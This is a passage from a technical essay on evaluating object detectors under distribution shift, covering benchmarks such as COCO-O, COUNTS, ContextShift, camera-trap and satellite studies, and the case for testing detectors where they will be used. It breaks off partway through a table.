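To calculate effective robustness, Mao and colleagues fitted a line to 11 older detectors and found a slope of 0.45. Their formula is

$$\mathrm{ER} = \mathrm{mAP}_{\text{COCO-O}} - 0.45 \times \mathrm{mAP}_{\text{COCO}}$$

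For Faster R-CNN, the baseline is 0.45 × 37.4, or 16.8, so its effective robustness is 16.4 − 16.8 = −0.4. For DETR, the baseline is 0.45 × 42.0, or 18.9, so its effective robustness is 17.1 − 18.9 = −1.8. DETR scores higher than Faster R-CNN on COCO-O, but lower than would be expected of an older detector with the same COCO score as DETR.

Because the formula has no constant term, a detector has positive effective robustness exactly when it keeps more than 45% of its COCO score. Faster R-CNN keeps 44% and DETR 41%. The size of the effective robustness also depends on the COCO score. A detector that keeps 50% gets +1.5 if its COCO score is 30 and +3 if it is 60, so a strong detector can appear more robust than a weak one that loses the same share.

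Mao and colleagues tested more than 100 detectors and found that many designs that improved COCO scores brought little or no effective robustness. They single out DETR and a related detector as especially fragile. In the weather photographs, however, DETR scores higher than Faster R-CNN and keeps 71% of its COCO score, against 67% for Faster R-CNN. Its poor overall result comes mostly from the artwork, especially the cartoons and sketches. A farm that needs a detector for fog and snow would therefore draw the wrong conclusion from the overall average.

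The weather photographs are the only domain that resembles what many outdoor cameras record, and they make up one sixth of the average. Few detectors will ever need to find a dog in a tattoo. An image can be unaltered and still be unlike anything a detector will encounter in use. Sketches remove both colour and texture, so they can be a useful stress test of whether a detector depends on them. But the same argument supports using artificial images, and a sketch is no better for this purpose because a person drew it.

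COCO-O also fits the argument from unforeseen changes less well than ImageNetV2 does, because someone had to think of each condition, such as "sketch" or "tattoo", before searching for it. The search results still include changes that nobody named, such as bicycles half buried in snow.

### Everyday conditions

*COUNTS* (2025) stays closer to ordinary photographs. Its 222,234 images cover 35 object classes and are divided into 14 domains: dim light, painting, snow, sand, handmade objects, street, road, water, grass, indoor, mountain, sky, tree and occlusion, where something partly hides the main object. *COUNTS* used captions to select more than five million candidates from existing public collections, then kept only images that two people independently assigned to the same domain.

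Some of these collections had missing or inaccurate boxes, so annotators drew new ones for about 23,000 validation and test images. Missing boxes did little harm in training, but they made test results unreliable, and unlabelled cows in a generated background would do the same.

The dataset is large enough to train detectors as well as test them, so researchers can choose which conditions to include in training. In the main experiment, training used eight domains, and the other six appeared only in the test. The table again gives mAP for Faster R-CNN and DETR.

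| Test images | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|
| Validation images | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| Sky | 17.8 | 21.1 |
| Grass | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| Dim light | 14.0 | 20.9 |
| Occlusion | 13.9 | 18.3 |
| Handmade objects | 13.4 | 15.9 |
| Water | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| Mean of the six new domains | 14.2 | 17.8 |

(The means here are simple averages of the six scores. The paper prints slightly lower ones, 13.5 and 16.8.)

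Both detectors lost about half of their validation score, and even the best detector in the experiment lost more than 40%. Some of this loss comes from harder images rather than unfamiliar conditions. Partly hidden objects are harder to find than fully visible ones even for a detector that has trained on thousands of them, and objects against the sky are often far away. Training a second detector on all 14 domains and testing it on the same images would separate the two effects. If it scored 20 where the first scored 14, six points of the loss would come from the missing training data and the rest from harder images.

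On these photographs DETR keeps 51% of its validation score, the same as Faster R-CNN, so the fragility it showed on COCO-O does not appear here. Which part of the detector matters more also differs between the two benchmarks. The backbone extracts features from the image, and the head turns those features into boxes and classes. Mao and colleagues found that giving Faster R-CNN a newer backbone, PVTv2-B2, raised its COCO-O score by 8.5 points, while a newer head, SABL, raised it by only 1.6. In *COUNTS*, the same backbone added 0.6 points to the mean score across the six new domains, and the same head added 3.1.

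The two studies differ in both their training and test images, so it isn't clear which difference causes the disagreement. Either way, a result on one natural shift may not carry over to another, which is the same objection that supporters of natural shifts make to edited images.

### Images chosen because a detector failed

Natural images are most useful when they reveal an error that nobody would have thought to test for. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) looked for such errors by running EfficientDet-D7, then one of the strongest detectors trained on COCO, on the training images of OpenImages, about 1.9 million photographs with labels for 600 classes. They kept the 43,860 images in which the detector had a confidence above 0.8 and was apparently wrong, either because its box matched no label or because it gave the wrong class.

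Many of these apparent errors came from bad labels, or from objects that people would find difficult too. Five annotators therefore reviewed each image, and a majority had to agree that the object was clearly visible and that the detector had misclassified it. Only 7,934 images passed. The detector had called a shark an airplane, a coin a clock and a moth an umbrella. COCO has no fish class and few underwater photographs, which may explain some of these errors. Someone designing composites to test for false airplanes would probably not have included a shark.

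Lau and colleagues then had annotators label all objects of COCO's 80 classes in these images and tested seven detectors on them. Six of the seven have scores on COCO's validation set:

| Detector | COCO, mAP | New images, mAP | New images, ignoring unfamiliar classes, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
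| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

EfficientDet-D7 lost 75% of its score. Much of that loss involves objects that belong to no COCO class, such as the shark, rather than familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. Scores nearly double in the last column, which excludes false alarms on such unfamiliar objects. With that exclusion, Faster R-CNN scores slightly higher on the new images than on COCO, though the version tested is much weaker than the one in the COCO-O study.

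The remaining losses still can't serve as an estimate of how often detectors fail. Suppose a farm's detector makes a mistake in 300 of 10,000 frames, a failure rate of 3%. If the farm retests the detector on only those 300 frames, the detector will fail on all of them. The images that Lau and colleagues kept are only about 0.4% of the collection they searched. That isn't the failure rate either, because they left out missed objects, errors made with less confidence, and anything blurred or partly hidden.

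Choosing images this way also distorts comparisons between detectors, because it most lowers the score of the detector used to select them. Taori and colleagues found a clear case in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because one classifier, a ResNet-50, got them wrong. Classifiers with lower standard accuracy than the ResNet-50 were close to guessing on ImageNet-A. Among those with higher accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. This steep rise begins at the ResNet-50's accuracy, and the natural shifts without such selection show no similar rise.

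The results for EfficientDet fit this explanation. D2, D4 and D7 are successively larger versions of one design, and the score on COCO rises with each increase in size. The score on the new images rises from D2 to D4 but falls from D4 to D7, whose errors were used to select those images. Lau and colleagues take the low scores of newer detectors as a sign that progress on COCO has not brought robustness. That may be right, but the selection of images explains D7's low score at least as well. The same images would be a fairer test of a detector that was not used to select them and does not resemble D7.

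### When the training data already contain the shift

In 2023, a few detectors did far better on COCO-O than the rest. GLIP-L, trained on many images paired with text, lost only 3.4 points between COCO and COCO-O. EVA, a very large model trained on much more than COCO, scored highest. *GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reported an even higher score for a detector built on DINOv3, a family of image networks trained on up to 1.7 billion unlabelled images.

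| Detector | COCO, mAP | COCO-O, mAP | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| ViTDet-H, best without additional data in 2023 | 58.7 | 34.3 | +7.9 |
| GLIP-L | 51.4 | 48.0 | +24.9 |
| EVA | 64.2 | 57.8 | +28.9 |
| Detector on DINOv3, 2026 | about 65.6 | 66.3 | +36.7 |

The COCO score in the last row is calculated from the other two figures using the formula. If it is right, there is no longer a drop from COCO to COCO-O. Chen and colleagues also propose a method that repeats part of the network's computation for each image, but it adds only a quarter of a point, so nearly all of the improvement since 2023 came from the detector they started with.

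This detector may still do worse on drawings than on photographs, despite its equal scores on COCO and COCO-O. COCO-O has about four labelled objects per image, while COCO's validation set has more than seven, and the less crowded images might well be easier. That could offset some of the loss from the change of style. Still, the detector scores no lower on COCO-O than on COCO, whereas standard detectors lost more than half of their score in 2023.

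One explanation is that training on so many images produces features that work under almost any conditions. Another, which Mao and colleagues themselves warned about, is that the large models succeed because their training images included many sketches, cartoons and tattoos. Both explanations may be partly true, and the scores alone are not enough to separate them.

If a detector scores well on sketches because it trained on a million of them, the score still shows that it is good at sketches, provided that the training data did not contain the test images. That is enough for someone who needs a detector for sketches. But the score is weak evidence of how the detector will perform under unforeseen conditions that its training did not cover, such as a spider's web across an infrared lens.

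Sketches are OOD relative to COCO's training photographs, but they may not be OOD relative to the data used to pretrain the network. Effective robustness has the same problem because its baseline comes from older detectors trained on far less data. A value of +36.7 measures how far the new detector is from those older ones, but not how much of the difference is due to a better method and how much to broader data. Comparing detectors trained on the same images would separate the two effects, but few laboratories can afford to train several detectors on a billion images each.

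The training data of multimodal language models, which accept both images and text, are mostly secret, so *COUNTS* instead defines the shift relative to the examples in the user's prompt. The models had to name the object inside a marked box, choosing from a list. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, was right 59% of the time with no example, 67% with one example from the same domain as the test image, and 36% with one from a different domain. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figures were 66%, 65% and 55%. Many of the detailed scores are multiples of one seventh or one ninth, which suggests that some groups contained very few test images, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The experiment also shows that an unsuitable example can mislead a model, which is different from a shift away from the training data because it can happen even when the model has seen millions of images like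 the one in the test.

A tester can ensure that the training data contains no exact copies of the test photographs by using photographs taken after the developer stopped collecting that data. The tester needs access to the training data to find out whether it contains similar photographs.

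## The case for testing in the place of use

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two detectors. Detector A finds 95% of cows by day and 40% at night, while detector B finds 85% by day and 70% at night. On a farm where a tenth of the cows in the frames appear at night, A finds 89.5% overall and B finds 83.5%. On a farm where half of them appear at night, A finds 67.5% and B finds 77.5%. Which detector is better depends on the share of cows that appear at night, so a buyer who doesn't know that share can't choose between them.

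People who want to test in the place of use conclude from cases like this that a test can be valid only for a particular use, so nobody can judge its validity until someone has stated that use.

A buyer could try to avoid a new test by taking the day and night results from an existing one and weighting them by the farm's own proportions of day and night frames. This works only if "night" means much the same in both places. The existing test may have used a floodlit yard, while the farm may have infrared cameras over an unlit field. The method also works only for conditions that somebody recorded. A random sample of the farm's own frames includes spider webs and feed troughs in their real proportions, even if nobody has listed them. Brunswik claimed this advantage for representative design.

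### From a specification to a sample

Engineers who build automated vehicles write down an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which they design a system, such as kinds of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A farm could write an ODD for its cattle detector, which might cover fixed cameras three to five metres above the ground, cattle up to 60 metres away, daylight and infrared light, and rain but not dense fog. In dense fog, the detector is outside its ODD and the farm has to count its cows some other way.

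A sampling plan needs both the limits of use and the frequency of each condition within them, but an ODD need not give the frequencies. The tester starts by listing the factors that could matter, such as site, camera model, season, hour, weather, ground, distance and how much of the animal is hidden. Many of the frequencies are easy to estimate. Camera logs and weather records cover several factors, and a person can sort a few hundred randomly chosen frames by the others.

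Rare hazards need to be sampled separately. Suppose the farm most wants to know whether the detector finds cattle that have strayed onto a road, and one frame in 1,000 shows this. A random sample of 5,000 frames would contain about five examples. Estimating a recall of around 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 examples, so the farm would have to label some 60,000 random frames. It can instead collect 60 examples deliberately, and weight them by how often the hazard really occurs when it calculates an overall figure. The examples should come from 60 separate occasions, because 60 successive frames of one cow provide little more information than one frame. Using the detector to look for examples would turn up only the cattle it already finds, so reports from drivers would be a better guide.

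The tester must also decide what to keep out of the training data. If the farm will use the detector only on the 20 cameras that supplied the training images, the tester should use later footage from those cameras. If the developer will sell the detector to other farms, the tester has to keep all footage from some farms out of the training data and test on those farms.

### Camera traps at new locations

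Camera traps show why it is a mistake to hold out individual images for testing. A camera trap stays in one place and photographs the same trees and rocks thousands of times. If a tester divides its frames at random, the same background appears in both the training and the test images, and a network can score well partly by associating that background with the animals that appear there.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the effect with 57,868 images from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest. The locations were close enough together to have the same species. Ten locations supplied the training images, nine others supplied the test of new locations, and one served for validation. At the ten familiar locations, the researchers trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd days. Splitting the images at a single date had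 made the test harder, because the vegetation and the mix of species changed with the seasons. Alternating days removed that difficulty and left location as the main difference between the two tests. (A farm that will run its detector next year would want the seasonal changes left in.)

A classifier that saw the whole image was wrong on 19.1% of animals at familiar locations and 41.0% at new ones. When it saw only the part inside a hand-drawn box around the animal, its error rate fell to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones. Cropping out most of the background more than halved the error rate, but it was still more than twice as high at new locations. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Beery and colleagues found that detectors also generalized poorly, though better than classifiers.

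In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed using a general detector to find animals of any kind, then a classifier trained on a small number of local images to identify the species. This is now the usual arrangement, most often with MegaDetector as the detector.

Some detectors are still tested on familiar locations. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes a detector for 31 classes, mostly British mammals, and reports a false-negative rate of 0.17%. The test images came from the same pool as the training images, and the paper warns that the result doesn't show how well the detector would work at a new site, with a new camera or in a new season.

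Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, came closer to a field test. He combined MegaDetector with DeepFaune, a classifier he had trained further on British species, and tested the pair on photographs from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science project. Of the 21,640 candidate photographs, 1,039 were also in his training archive. He removed every sequence that contained any of these, which left 20,212 photographs.

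His system was right on 88.8% of these, counting empty frames that it correctly left empty. The latest standard version of DeepFaune scored 56.5%, mostly because it calls every squirrel "squirrel", while the strict score requires "red squirrel" or "grey squirrel". When Fergus scored both systems with DeepFaune's broader names, the standard version was slightly ahead, at 91.4% against 88.8%. Which system is better therefore depends on the intended use. In Britain the red squirrel is protected and the grey is an invasive species, so a trap that must catch only greys needs the strict score. The broader score is right for a survey that only needs to know whether squirrels are present.

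These accuracies cover the detector and the classifier together, so they don't show how many animals MegaDetector missed. The standard version's lead is also uncertain, because it was not statistically significant when Fergus accounted for the similarity between photographs from the same contributor. He also tested a version of his own system built on the newer DeepFaune. On 1,850 photographs from the 26 contributors with no images in the training archive, all three systems scored between 89.9% and 90.6%.

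Allowing for groups in the test data, such as images from the same site, can greatly change the estimated uncertainty. Suppose a test contains 10,000 cows, 500 from each of 20 sites, and the detector finds 95% of them at ten sites and 65% at the other ten. Overall recall is 80%. If the tester treats the cows as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.8 percentage points. If the tester instead repeatedly draws 20 whole sites at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates recall each time, the interval is about ±7 points, which better reflects the uncertainty for a buyer with a new site.

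*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) used this method to test a classifier for African wildlife on three collections that were absent from its training data. It resampled 5,632 groups of images. Each group was a camera site in two collections and an image sequence in the third, which has no site identifiers. The paper also used at most 1,000 images of each class from each collection, so the test doesn't preserve the animals' real frequencies.

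### Satellite images of other climates and disasters

Satellite images let a tester compare places on a much larger scale. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2025) presents three test collections, together called RWDS. The first divides images from around the world into tropical, arid and temperate zones, and keeps the 16 object classes with at least 30 examples in each zone. The second covers floods in India and the United States, and the third four hurricanes in North America. In the disaster images, the detector has to find buildings and mark each as damaged or undamaged.

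The researchers trained six detectors on each zone, country or hurricane separately and tested them on all the others in the same collection. They also trained detectors on several sources together. The table gives the mAP of Grounding DINO, one of the two strongest detectors in the study. The last column comes from the supplement to *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*.

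| Test images | Trained on the same source | Trained on one other source (average) | Trained on all other sources | Trained on all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical | 12.9 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| Arid | 10.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 13.8 |
| Temperate | 13.1 | 7.1 | 9.3 | 12.9 |
| Floods, India | 6.7 | 3.3 | | 6.9 |
| Floods, US | 31.3 | 10.8 | | 31.2 |
| Hurricane Florence | 39.3 | 17.4 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
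| Hurricane Michael | 24.2 | 9.3 | 12.8 | 24.7 |
| Hurricane Harvey | 31.0 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 32.2 |
| Hurricane Matthew | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Every score in a row comes from the same test images, so harder images can't explain the differences along a row. The main experiment in *COUNTS* could not rule that explanation out. However, the arid zone has only about 43,000 labelled objects for training, against 117,000 for the tropical zone and 125,000 for the temperate one. This shortage of local data may be why a detector trained on the two other zones together did slightly better on arid images than one trained on arid images alone.

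Across all six detectors, training on another source instead of the local one lowered scores by 7–56% in the climate zones, 51–93% in the floods and 53–86% in the hurricanes. Faster R-CNN had the largest drop, scoring 25.5 on American floods when trained on American floods but 1.8 when trained on Indian ones.

Some of the percentage losses overstate the drop because the scores were low to begin with. Faster R-CNN's 78% loss on Hurricane Matthew is a fall from 1.5 to 0.3, and Al-Emadi and colleagues suspect that labelling errors and class imbalance in those images hurt every detector's performance. No detector scored above 13.1, even in its own climate zone.

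The column for training on the same source seldom applies to disaster relief, because nobody has labelled images of the next hurricane. Relief workers can more realistically train on all earlier hurricanes, but the results vary widely. Grounding DINO kept 72% of its local score on Florence but only 30% on Harvey, so a team that had tested on Florence would have greatly overestimated the detector's performance on Harvey.

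An average over regions can also hide the result for the region a user cares about. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of natural shifts for several tasks, includes satellite images for classifying land use, with far fewer from Africa than from the Americas, so it scores land-use classifiers by their accuracy in the worst region. That makes sense for a system meant to serve every region, but an agency that works only in Kenya needs the result for Kenya.

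### Landmines in Italy and the United States

A detector's rank can change as much as its score. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of nine kinds of detector to find two types of landmine lying on the ground, using inert or imitation mines. The training images show grass and gravel in Italy. One test uses other Italian images, and the other uses images from the United States, with different vegetation, slopes, camera angles and distances. The table gives recall and mAP at an overlap of 0.5 for four of the 35 versions.

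| Detector | Italy, mAP (rank) | US, mAP (rank) | Italy, recall | US, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-S | 90.8 (1st) | 47.0 (15th) | 84.7 | 39.7 |
| YOLO11-L | 90.6 (2nd) | 52.9 (6th) | 84.3 | 43.0 |
| RF-DETR-L | 88.0 (18th) | 79.9 (1st) | 80.5 | 67.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 86.5 (23rd) | 74.6 (2nd) | 78.5 | 57.5 |

A team that chose its detector by the Italian test would have picked YOLOv12-S, which missed 60% of the mines in the American images. RF-DETR-L, which ranked 18th on the Italian test, missed about a third of them. The researchers set each detector's confidence threshold on Italian validation images before measuring recall, much as a team would have to do before going to a new country.

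RF-DETR-L contains a network pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, which may have helped it. But two versions of Faster R-CNN came second and third without such a network, ahead of a smaller version of RF-DETR that had one. Each version was trained only once, and among the YOLO11 detectors the US score is 49.4 for the small version, 39.1 for the medium and 52.9 for the large, so differences of a few points may be chance. The 33-point gap between RF-DETR-L and YOLOv12-S is much less likely to be chance.

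The American images come from a new place, but they aren't a representative sample of a minefield. About 81% of them contain a mine, compared with 27% of the Italian test images, and most frames in a real survey would contain none. Precision depends on how often the object appears, so this high share inflates it. One detector, D-FINE-XL, found 76% of the mines in Italy and only 36% in the United States, yet its precision rose from 91% to 98%.

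Labeling errors can look like a failure to generalize. An earlier release of these images swapped the numbers of the two mine types in the American labels. Five YOLOv8 detectors trained on that release averaged 10.1 on the American images. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the labels and rescored the same detections, the average rose to 35.0. On the Italian test images, detectors trained on the corrected labels scored 87.5 against those labels and 43.0 against the old ones. The wrong labels therefore lowered scores about as much as moving from Italy to the United States did.

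### Different names for the same objects

Two collections can also label the same object differently without either being wrong, and a detector trained on one and tested on the other then scores lower because the labels differ. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this loss in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*. They trained Faster R-CNN separately on two collections of everyday photographs (COCO and Objects365) and two of street scenes photographed from cars (Cityscapes and BDD100K), then tested each trained detector on all four.

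They scored each detector twice. The first score counts only classes whose names appear in both collections. For the second, CLIP, a language-and-image model, compares each name the detector gave with the names in the test collection and replaces it with the closest one if the two are similar enough. The boxes don't change, so any gain from the first score to the second comes from names alone. The table gives mAP for five of the twelve pairs.

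| Trained on | Tested on | Shared names only | Closest name | Detector trained on the test collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects365 | COCO | 28.6 | 32.2 | 37.6 |
| BDD100K | Cityscapes | 27.5 | 28.7 | 40.2 |
| COCO | Cityscapes | 20.6 | 23.5 | 40.2 |
| COCO | BDD100K | 13.1 | 16.0 | 29.8 |
| Cityscapes | COCO | 1.5 | 3.0 | 37.6 |

(The paper's discussion reverses the direction of these transfers. The directions here follow the labels of its results table, which agree with its abstract.)

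Matching names added between 1.2 and 3.6 points in all twelve pairs. Between the two everyday collections, this recovered a good part of the loss. The detector trained on Objects365 was 9 points behind the one trained on COCO and gained 3.6. The detector trained on Cityscapes was 36 points behind and gained only 1.5. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that visual differences dominate in the hardest cases, and the numbers broadly support this. The exact shares are less reliable, because the last column covers all the classes in a collection while the first score covers only the shared ones, and a follow-up table in the paper gives gains that don't match these.

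The differences that remain after matching class names aren't all visual, either, because annotators may have followed different rules. For example, one team may have drawn boxes around distant cars while another ignored them. A farm that tests a ready-made detector on its own frames avoids much of this problem, because it can label the frames according to what it needs to count.

### Standards and law

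Safety engineers also tie tests to a stated use. ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a working detector failing to recognize a pedestrian in an unusual costume. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, and its goal is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazards. Developers can stage or simulate known hazards, but finding unknown ones requires a wider search, including driving in the conditions of use.

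Article 10(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires the data behind a high-risk system, including the test data, to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and obliges providers to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. After a postponement in July 2026, these duties apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment and policing, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into certain regulated products. A program that counts cows would not normally be high-risk. Neither article prescribes a sampling plan, so a provider could comply without testing at a random sample of sites.

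### What testing in place costs

The rarest events are often the most important, and a single site may supply too few of them. To show with 95% confidence that a detector finds at least 99% of cattle on the road, a farm needs about 300 separate occasions without a miss. If cattle stray onto the road twice a month, that takes more than 12 years, and by then the farm will have replaced the cameras and the detector. Pooling data from many farms shortens the wait, but then most of the sample comes from other farms.

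Labels are also expensive. Beery, Van Horn and Perona collected boxes from three to ten workers for each of their 57,868 camera-trap images. Lekhak and colleagues went through all 33,771 landmine images by hand, and three reviewers then checked every change. A large company can afford this for each new market, but a single farm probably can't, and may have to settle for a few hundred labeled frames, which would give a wide confidence interval.

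Even after all this work, the result may not hold at the next site, as the hurricane example shows. A developer who can label 2,000 frames will usually learn more about farms in general by labeling 100 frames from each of 20 farms than by labeling all 2,000 from one farm.

Like the photographs of cows on beaches, a field test doesn't isolate causes. The American landmine images differ from the Italian ones in terrain, plants, light, viewpoint and the look of the mines, so Lekhak and colleagues can't say how much each difference contributed to the drop in performance. A team that wants to improve YOLOv12-S can't tell from the score whether to collect more images of American soil or more images taken from farther away. The researchers recommend test sets that vary one condition at a time.

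## What goes wrong when the background changes

A detector can miss a cow against an unfamiliar background, or report cows that aren't there. On a farm, the first error can mean losing track of a calf, and the second can send staff out repeatedly to check on a boulder. AP combines both errors in one number, so Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, counted them separately. They edited COCO photographs and tested five detectors on them, including Faster R-CNN, Deformable DETR and three recent fast models (YOLO26M, RF-DETR-L and D-FINE-L).

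The study starts from the 4,952 photographs in COCO's 2017 validation set that contain at least one labelled object. Zlotnikov and colleagues edited them in three ways:

- They rotated, shrank, enlarged or moved one object within its own scene, and used a program to fill the hole it left.
- They replaced everything outside the labelled objects with a solid colour, a smooth gradient or soft, blotchy noise.
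- They cut out an object and pasted it into a photograph from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

Of the 131,885 images in the published collection, 107,764 are edited and the rest are unedited copies for comparison. None of the edited images shows an object on a natural background, because the test program creates those composites as it runs.

### Measuring how well an object fits a scene

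To choose natural backgrounds, the researchers needed a number for how well an object and a scene go together. They ran YOLO-World, a detector that accepts any class name as text, on all of Places365 and recorded which of COCO's 80 classes it found in each photograph. From these records they calculated the normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) of every pair of object and scene:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(o,p) = \frac{\log_2 P(o,p) - \log_2\big(P(o)\,P(p)\big)}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}$$

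Here $P(o)$ is the share of photographs that contain object $o$, $P(p)$ is the share that show scene $p$, and $P(o,p)$ is the share that do both. Suppose that of every 1,024 photographs, 16 contain a cow, 8 show a pasture and 4 show a cow in a pasture. If cows and pastures were unrelated, one photograph in 8,192 would show both. In fact one in 256 does, which is 32 times as many. The numerator is therefore $\log_2 32 = 5$ and the denominator is $\log_2 256 = 8$, so the NPMI is 5/8, or 0.625.

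Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) ranges from −1, for an object and a scene that never occur together, to 1, for a pair that always occur together. A value of 0 means they occur together as often as expected by chance. In *ContextShift*, pizza has an NPMI of 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

These values depend on what YOLO-World detects. If it misses cows on beaches, the NPMI of cows and beaches is too low, and the "least compatible" scenes are partly the scenes where detectors already perform poorly. The researchers also calculated NPMI from the output of each of the five tested detectors, and the results correlated with the YOLO-World values at 0.68 to 0.78. That agreement doesn't rule out the problem, because all of the detectors may miss the same cows.

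### More missed objects, fewer detections

For the main test, the researchers took 1,079 photographs, each with a single labelled object from one of 30 classes, and pasted each object onto 30 backgrounds that ranged from poorly to highly compatible. Their program trims the object's outline, softens its edge, adjusts its brightness towards that of the new scene and blurs it slightly. The error counts include only detections with a confidence of at least 0.25. The table compares the results with those on the original photographs.

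| Detector | AP, as a share of the original | Missed objects | False alarms | All detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26M | 0.93 | +159% | −48% | −36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.89 | +227% | −42% | −35% |
| D-FINE-L | 0.87 | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| Deformable DETR | 0.81 | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| RF-DETR-L | 0.78 | +184% | −53% | −43% |

All five detectors missed many more objects and produced fewer detections overall, a pattern Zlotnikov and colleagues call "prediction suppression". Faster R-CNN had the largest increase in misses but kept a larger share of its AP than three of the other detectors.

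The percentage increase in missed objects depends heavily on how many the detector missed to begin with. A rise of 227% takes a detector from 5 missed cows in 100 to 16, or from 20 to 65. A good detector can therefore show a larger percentage increase than a poor one while missing fewer cows.

AP can stay the same when a detector misses more objects on a new background, if it also raises fewer false alarms. Suppose a test contains ten cows. Ranked by confidence, the detector's detections on pasture are four cows, then six false alarms, then five cows. On a new background it finds only seven cows but raises no false alarms. Its interpolated AP is 0.7 in both cases.

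| | Pasture | New background |
|---|---|---|
| Cows found | 9 | 7 |
| Cows missed | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | 6 | 0 |
| All detections | 15 | 7 |
| AP | 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 |

Precision at the ninth cow found on pasture is 9/15, or 0.6, and this value applies to the last five cows found there. The number of missed cows triples, but AP stays the same. A farm that only needs to know whether any animals are in the field might prefer the new result, but a farm counting its herd would not.

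The drop in false alarms is much weaker evidence about the detectors than the rise in misses. Zlotnikov and colleagues used only backgrounds with no detectable objects, so that any detection would concern the pasted object. An ordinary COCO photograph contains many things that can cause false alarms, such as a statue of a horse or a chair that the annotators forgot to label. Removing them reduces false alarms, and therefore total detections, even if the detector handles the pasted object as before. Of the three changes that make up prediction suppression, only the rise in misses clearly involves the pasted object.

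The size of that rise also depends on how the researchers averaged over backgrounds. Their formula gives equal weight to equal stretches of the NPMI scale rather than to each composite. In a breakdown of a related test, the most compatible fifth of the composites covers about 60% of the scale, so this formula would give that fifth about 60% of the weight.

Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other ways of sorting the backgrounds. When they sorted by how often an object and a scene occur together, misses averaged over the groups rose by 19% for Faster R-CNN and 23% for RF-DETR-L but fell by 2–15% for the other three detectors. When they sorted by how similar the names of the object and scene are in spelling, which has nothing to do with how they look, misses rose by 40–126%. Total detections fell by about a third or more in every case. The change in misses therefore depended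 on the measure of compatibility, although the researchers conclude that suppression does not.

### Plain backgrounds and moved objects

The other edits had smaller effects on average, apart from rotation and shrinking. The table gives the mean over the five detectors, which covers only the edited object for the first four edits and all labelled objects for the plain backgrounds.

| Edit | AP, as a share of the original | Missed objects | False alarms |
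|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 0.57 | +94% | +6% |
| Shrunk | 0.81 | +106% | −18% |
| Moved | 0.94 | +16% | −20% |
| Enlarged | 1.05 | −9% | +5% |
| Noise background | 0.82 | +32% | −52% |
| Gradient background | 0.91 | +20% | −37% |
| Solid colour background | 0.95 | +13% | −41% |

*ContextShift* treats rotating, shrinking and moving a cow as changes of context, but rotating it by 90 degrees also changes how it looks, and shrinking it removes detail. Moving the cow changes only its surroundings, and caused far fewer extra misses.

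YOLO26M was more accurate against solid-colour backgrounds than in the original photographs. It missed 3% fewer objects and gave 40% fewer false alarms, and its AP rose by 5%. The researchers describe this as suppression because the number of detections fell by 9%, but that fall is a fault only if the lost detections were correct.

### A weak box or no box

A detector can miss a cow because it gives a good box a confidence below the threshold, or because it produces no usable box. Lowering the threshold recovers the cow only in the first case, and it also produces more false alarms.

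To separate these causes, Zlotnikov and colleagues defined a candidate as any box that overlaps an object's label with an IoU of at least 0.5 and has a confidence of at least 0.01. They measured the change in the share of objects with a candidate, and the change in confidence for objects that had one both before and after the edit. Suppose 90 of 100 cows have a candidate on pasture and 70 have one on a new background, a 22% drop. If the average confidence for cows with a candidate in both scenes falls from 0.80 to 0.78, a 2.5% drop, most of the damage appears to come from missing boxes.

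They ran this test on a version of the natural-background experiment that used all 4,952 photographs and scored one randomly chosen object in each. Misses rose less in this version, by 24–72%. The table divides the composites into five equal groups by compatibility.

| NPMI of object and scene | Share of objects with a candidate | Confidence of the surviving candidates |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
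| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
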